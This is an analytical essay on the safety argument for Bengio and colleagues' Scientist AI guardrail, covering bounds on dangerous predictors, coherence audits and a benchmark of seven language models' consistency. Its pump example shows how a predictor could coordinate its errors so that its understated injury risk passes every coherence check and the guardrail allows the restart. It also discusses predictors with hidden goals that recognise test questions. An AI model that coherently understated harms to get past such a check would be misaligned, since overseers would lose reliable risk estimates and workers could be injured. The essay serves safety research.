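The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They group predictors into loss bands, so that all predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior by the training objective. At every step of training,

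chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

- **R** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- **C** is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. The overall share is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R.

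If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how well one can argue that both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

The argument for a small C is consequence-invariance. If training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. The argument for a small R is that the harms considered require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it wrongly accepts 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

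They note that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors are probably far from independent. A predictor that underrates one kind of psychological harm will probably do so in most of the 10,000 cases. If one predictor in 1,000 has that fault, R is at least about one in 1,000.

Their more formal estimate is sensitive to the same issue. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions concern the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 10% of its total squared error falls on those 100. If every direction is equally likely, their formula puts the share of dangerous predictors below 10⁻³¹³. If errors instead move together in blocks of 100 questions, and one block covers the harm, only 100 independent directions remain and the formula's upper limit rises to about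 1 in 1,400. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can be much more common if the errors that matter for harm lie along directions in which predictors vary a lot.

The theorem concerns the range of predictors that training could produce, much as a manufacturer might estimate how often a factory makes faulty brakes. A coherence audit tests only one trained predictor. An auditor can't work out R or C from the fact that a predictor passes, and can't certify any particular predictor's answers just because C × R is very small.

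### A coherent understatement of harm

Suppose an automated system proposes to restart a chemical pump. A restart can injure a worker only if a seal has cracked. The honest probabilities are 0.5 for a cracked seal and 0.4 for an injury given a cracked seal, so the probability of an injury is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. We assume for simplicity that the guardrail blocks any restart with an injury probability of 0.05 or more.

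| Predictor | P(cracked) | P(injury given cracked) | Implied P(injury) | Direct P(injury) | Coherent | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes | Blocked |
| Understates the direct answer only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.01 | No | Allowed |
| Also understates injury given a crack | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes | Allowed |
| Also understates the chance of a crack | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes | Allowed |

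The audit catches the predictor that understates only the direct answer, because the maximum gap is about 0.08, far above any sensible tolerance. But changing one more number makes the answers coherent again, and the restart still goes ahead.

Asking more questions doesn't solve this by itself. A predictor could start from the honest distribution, reduce the weight of every atom that includes an injury to a twentieth of its original value, and move the rest of that weight to the matching atom without an injury. Its answers would still come from a probability distribution, so they would pass every coherence check.

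Bengio and colleagues argue that the constraints that make a predictor accurate also penalise a consistent pattern of false answers. Asking more questions does increase the number of answers that the predictor has to change to keep a false answer consistent with the rest. Suppose an ambulance comes to the plant only after an injury. If the predictor lowers its probability of an injury to 0.01, it must also lower its probability of an ambulance from 0.18 to at most 0.01 to avoid contradicting itself.

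How hard it is for a predictor to coordinate its errors depends on how it computes its answers. If it computed each answer separately, it would need a matching error in every one. But if it computes them all from one internal model of the pump, a single wrong number in that model changes all the answers together and keeps them coherent. Coordination may therefore be easiest for the most coherent predictors.

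The training penalty for understating a probability of harm can also be tiny. Bengio and colleagues don't prescribe a particular objective, but suppose it is the average squared difference from the posterior. Giving 0.01 when the posterior is 0.20 adds 0.036 for that question. If such questions make up one in 10,000 training questions, the average rises by only 0.0000036. Ordinary errors of 0.05 on all questions would contribute 0.0025, about 700 times as much. The design therefore requires training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, but leaves the size of that weight to the developer.

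### Using questions with known answers

An auditor who knows some of the probabilities can rule out many answers that are coherent but too low. Suppose inspections show that half of such seals have cracked. Suppose also that 40 of 100 recorded restarts with a cracked seal injured someone, which supports a rate of at least 0.3 with 95% confidence. The probability of an injury must then be at least 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A direct answer of 0.01 is too low even if it is coherent with all the predictor's other answers.

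| What the auditor knows | Lowest possible P(injury) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| P(cracked) = 0.5 | 0 |
| P(injury given cracked) is at least 0.3 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0.15 |
| P(cracked) is between 0.4 and 0.6, and P(injury given cracked) is at least 0.3 | 0.12 |

The auditor needs to know both how often seals crack and how dangerous cracks are. Otherwise the predictor can understate whichever one the auditor doesn't know, by reporting that cracks almost never happen or that they are harmless.

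The lower limit also holds if injuries have other causes, which can only add to the risk. The auditor enters each known rate into the linear program as a constraint on the weights of the atoms, and the program finds the lowest probability of harm consistent with these rates. The method works even if a predictor recognises test questions and answers them honestly, because the limit comes from the records and applies to the harm estimate itself.

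The records must fit the case at hand. If the plant has switched to a new type of seal, 100 restarts with the old type may prove little. Bengio and colleagues similarly assume that every causal mechanism behind future events also operated in the past. For a new kind of harm with no record, the lowest possible probability stays at zero.

### Latent causes in current language models

Potash designed the earlier test of latent variables to check whether current models already give the same answer by both of Scientist AI's routes without being trained to. In the factory closure example, the correct probability that the news source was careful was 0.258. The chance of closure was 0.114 if the source was careful and 0.374 if it was careless, so the overall chance was 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

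Each model estimated these numbers in separate sessions. Other items covered which of three faults a machine had, how a charging method affected batteries, or whether a claim with several parts was true. The claims came from an existing dataset, with invented names so that models couldn't answer from memory. Some items included every relevant rate, while others used only words such as "usually".

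Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table shows the gap between each model's direct answer and the one implied by its other answers, averaged across 90 items. The last column is the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the direct answer's error.

| Model | Gap (log-odds) | Gap (percentage points) | Reasoning tokens per answer | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
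| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 400 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 500 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 16,900 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 7,200 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 4,400 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 6,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 1,100 | 0.40 |

The largest average gap was about 4.5 times the smallest. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 was not statistically significant, but both were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

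The gaps were close to zero on the source and fault items that stated every rate. They were largest on claims that had several parts and only verbal descriptions, reaching 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. The probabilities that a model gave to the possible hidden facts typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, so an audit that tested only these sums would have passed all seven models.

Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, while DeepSeek used about 40 times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and ranked third in coherence. These models differ in many other ways, but comparing wordings within each model also showed no clear relation, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13.

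In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. However, GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5, and Opus had only four. The relation is partly arithmetic, because when two answers differ widely, at least one must be far from the truth.

A guardrail also needs a rule for choosing between the two answers, because the more accurate one varied by model. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the one averaged over hidden causes was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku it was closer only 28% of the time. Over all questions, the averaged answer beat the direct one in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. So averaging doesn't automatically improve accuracy, at least in models without special training. A guardrail could compute both answers and act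 on the higher risk. This would have blocked the restart when the predictor understated the risk only in its direct answer, but it would also raise more false alarms.

Two mistakes on the battery items matter for guardrails because they concern the effects of an action. DeepSeek gave a probability of 0.6735 that a battery would keep its capacity if someone chose slow charging. That was the rate among slowly charged batteries, but technicians had used slow charging mostly on one production line. Correcting for the production line gives 0.605, the probability that DeepSeek's other answers implied. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging.

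Potash selected items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, because almost any answers agree when the correct probabilities are near 0 or 1. The results therefore don't show how these models would handle a harm with a one in 10,000 chance, and many guardrails would have to work in that range.

### Objections and replies

A predictor that matches the posterior can still underestimate a harm if the dataset lacks evidence of the hazard. Every good approximation of the posterior then shares the error. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it measures harm by the posterior's probabilities rather than by what actually happens. Bengio and colleagues reply that honesty, as they use the term, means reporting the posterior, which can be mistaken, and they leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. The two routes also don't provide independent evidence, because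 the same predictor supplies the numbers for both.

The Explainer may also leave out the cause that matters. Even if it can propose the right cause, a small sample can miss it. Suppose the predictor gives a cause a 1% chance, and the system averages over 20 sampled explanations. All 20 will omit the cause 82% of the time. If that cause would almost certainly lead to harm, the averaged risk will usually come out near zero instead of near 1%. The design partly addresses omissions by requiring the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true whenever a question involves someone making it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network may also hold information it can't express as statements, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

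The accuracy results concern typical questions, and questions about serious harm are rare. With enough training, the share of questions on which the predictor is wrongly confident should approach zero. But as with the rare questions about dam failures, even a tiny share could include every question about a certain weapon. The response is again to give harm questions a minimum weight in training, along with setting cautious thresholds and refusing to answer when uncertainty is large.

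A single honest mistake can cause harm without any coordination. If the predictor wrongly gives the toxin recipe a low probability of harm, the guardrail releases the answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists one-off honest mistakes among the risks that its argument doesn't cover, along with deliberate misuse and the safety of larger systems that act on the predictor's answers. This limit is reasonable for a theorem about hidden goals, but a guardrail's users need protection from honest mistakes as well as from errors that serve a hidden goal.

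A further objection is that the best predictor may itself pursue goals. The LessWrong forum discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes the argument that goal-directed reasoning is more general than simple rules, so a search for the model that best fits the data may find a goal-directed one. Bengio and colleagues reply that only the posterior has zero loss, and that before training reaches it, any hidden goal would have to appear as a rare, coordinated pattern of errors. But that pattern is rare among random networks, and the objection is that training may favour goal-directed ones. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that C is small, and counting random networks can't answer it.

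Nobody has shown that Scientist AI works in practice. Bengio and colleagues state what the step separating facts from claims must achieve but give no finished procedure for it. In September 2026, when Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the project, LawZero (2026) still described Scientist AI as a system in development. The design also doesn't start from an existing language model, so results from current models may not carry over. The closest training experiments are Dragonevskiy's on small language models, where penalizing incoherence made the model consistent but wrong in some runs.

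### What an audit could contribute

The posterior is coherent, so a failed audit proves that the predictor hasn't reached it. A pass doesn't prove that it has.

An audit can also test whether small risks accumulate into a large one. The guardrail evaluates one answer at a time, but the safety argument depends on the whole series being safe. If 100 answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, and the increases accumulate, the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to about 13%. The auditor can ask for the risk of each answer and of the whole series, and check whether the estimates are consistent.

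| Premise | What an audit can add | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is close to the posterior | Proof of a deviation, if the answers are incoherent | Accuracy on questions with known outcomes |
| The posterior recognises the relevant dangers | Lower limits on harm from known rates | Incident records and expert review of the data |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band (small R) | Counterexamples, if auditors test many networks in the same band | A structural argument, or a reliable way to sample each band |
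| Training doesn't favour dangerous predictors (small C) | Signs of a rising share of understated harms during training | Review of the training code, and experiments with repeated training runs |
| Individually acceptable answers are safe together | Comparison of single and combined risks | Simulations of whole deployments |

Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. The search could refute the claim that such predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it couldn't confirm the claim even if it found none, because it might have missed them.
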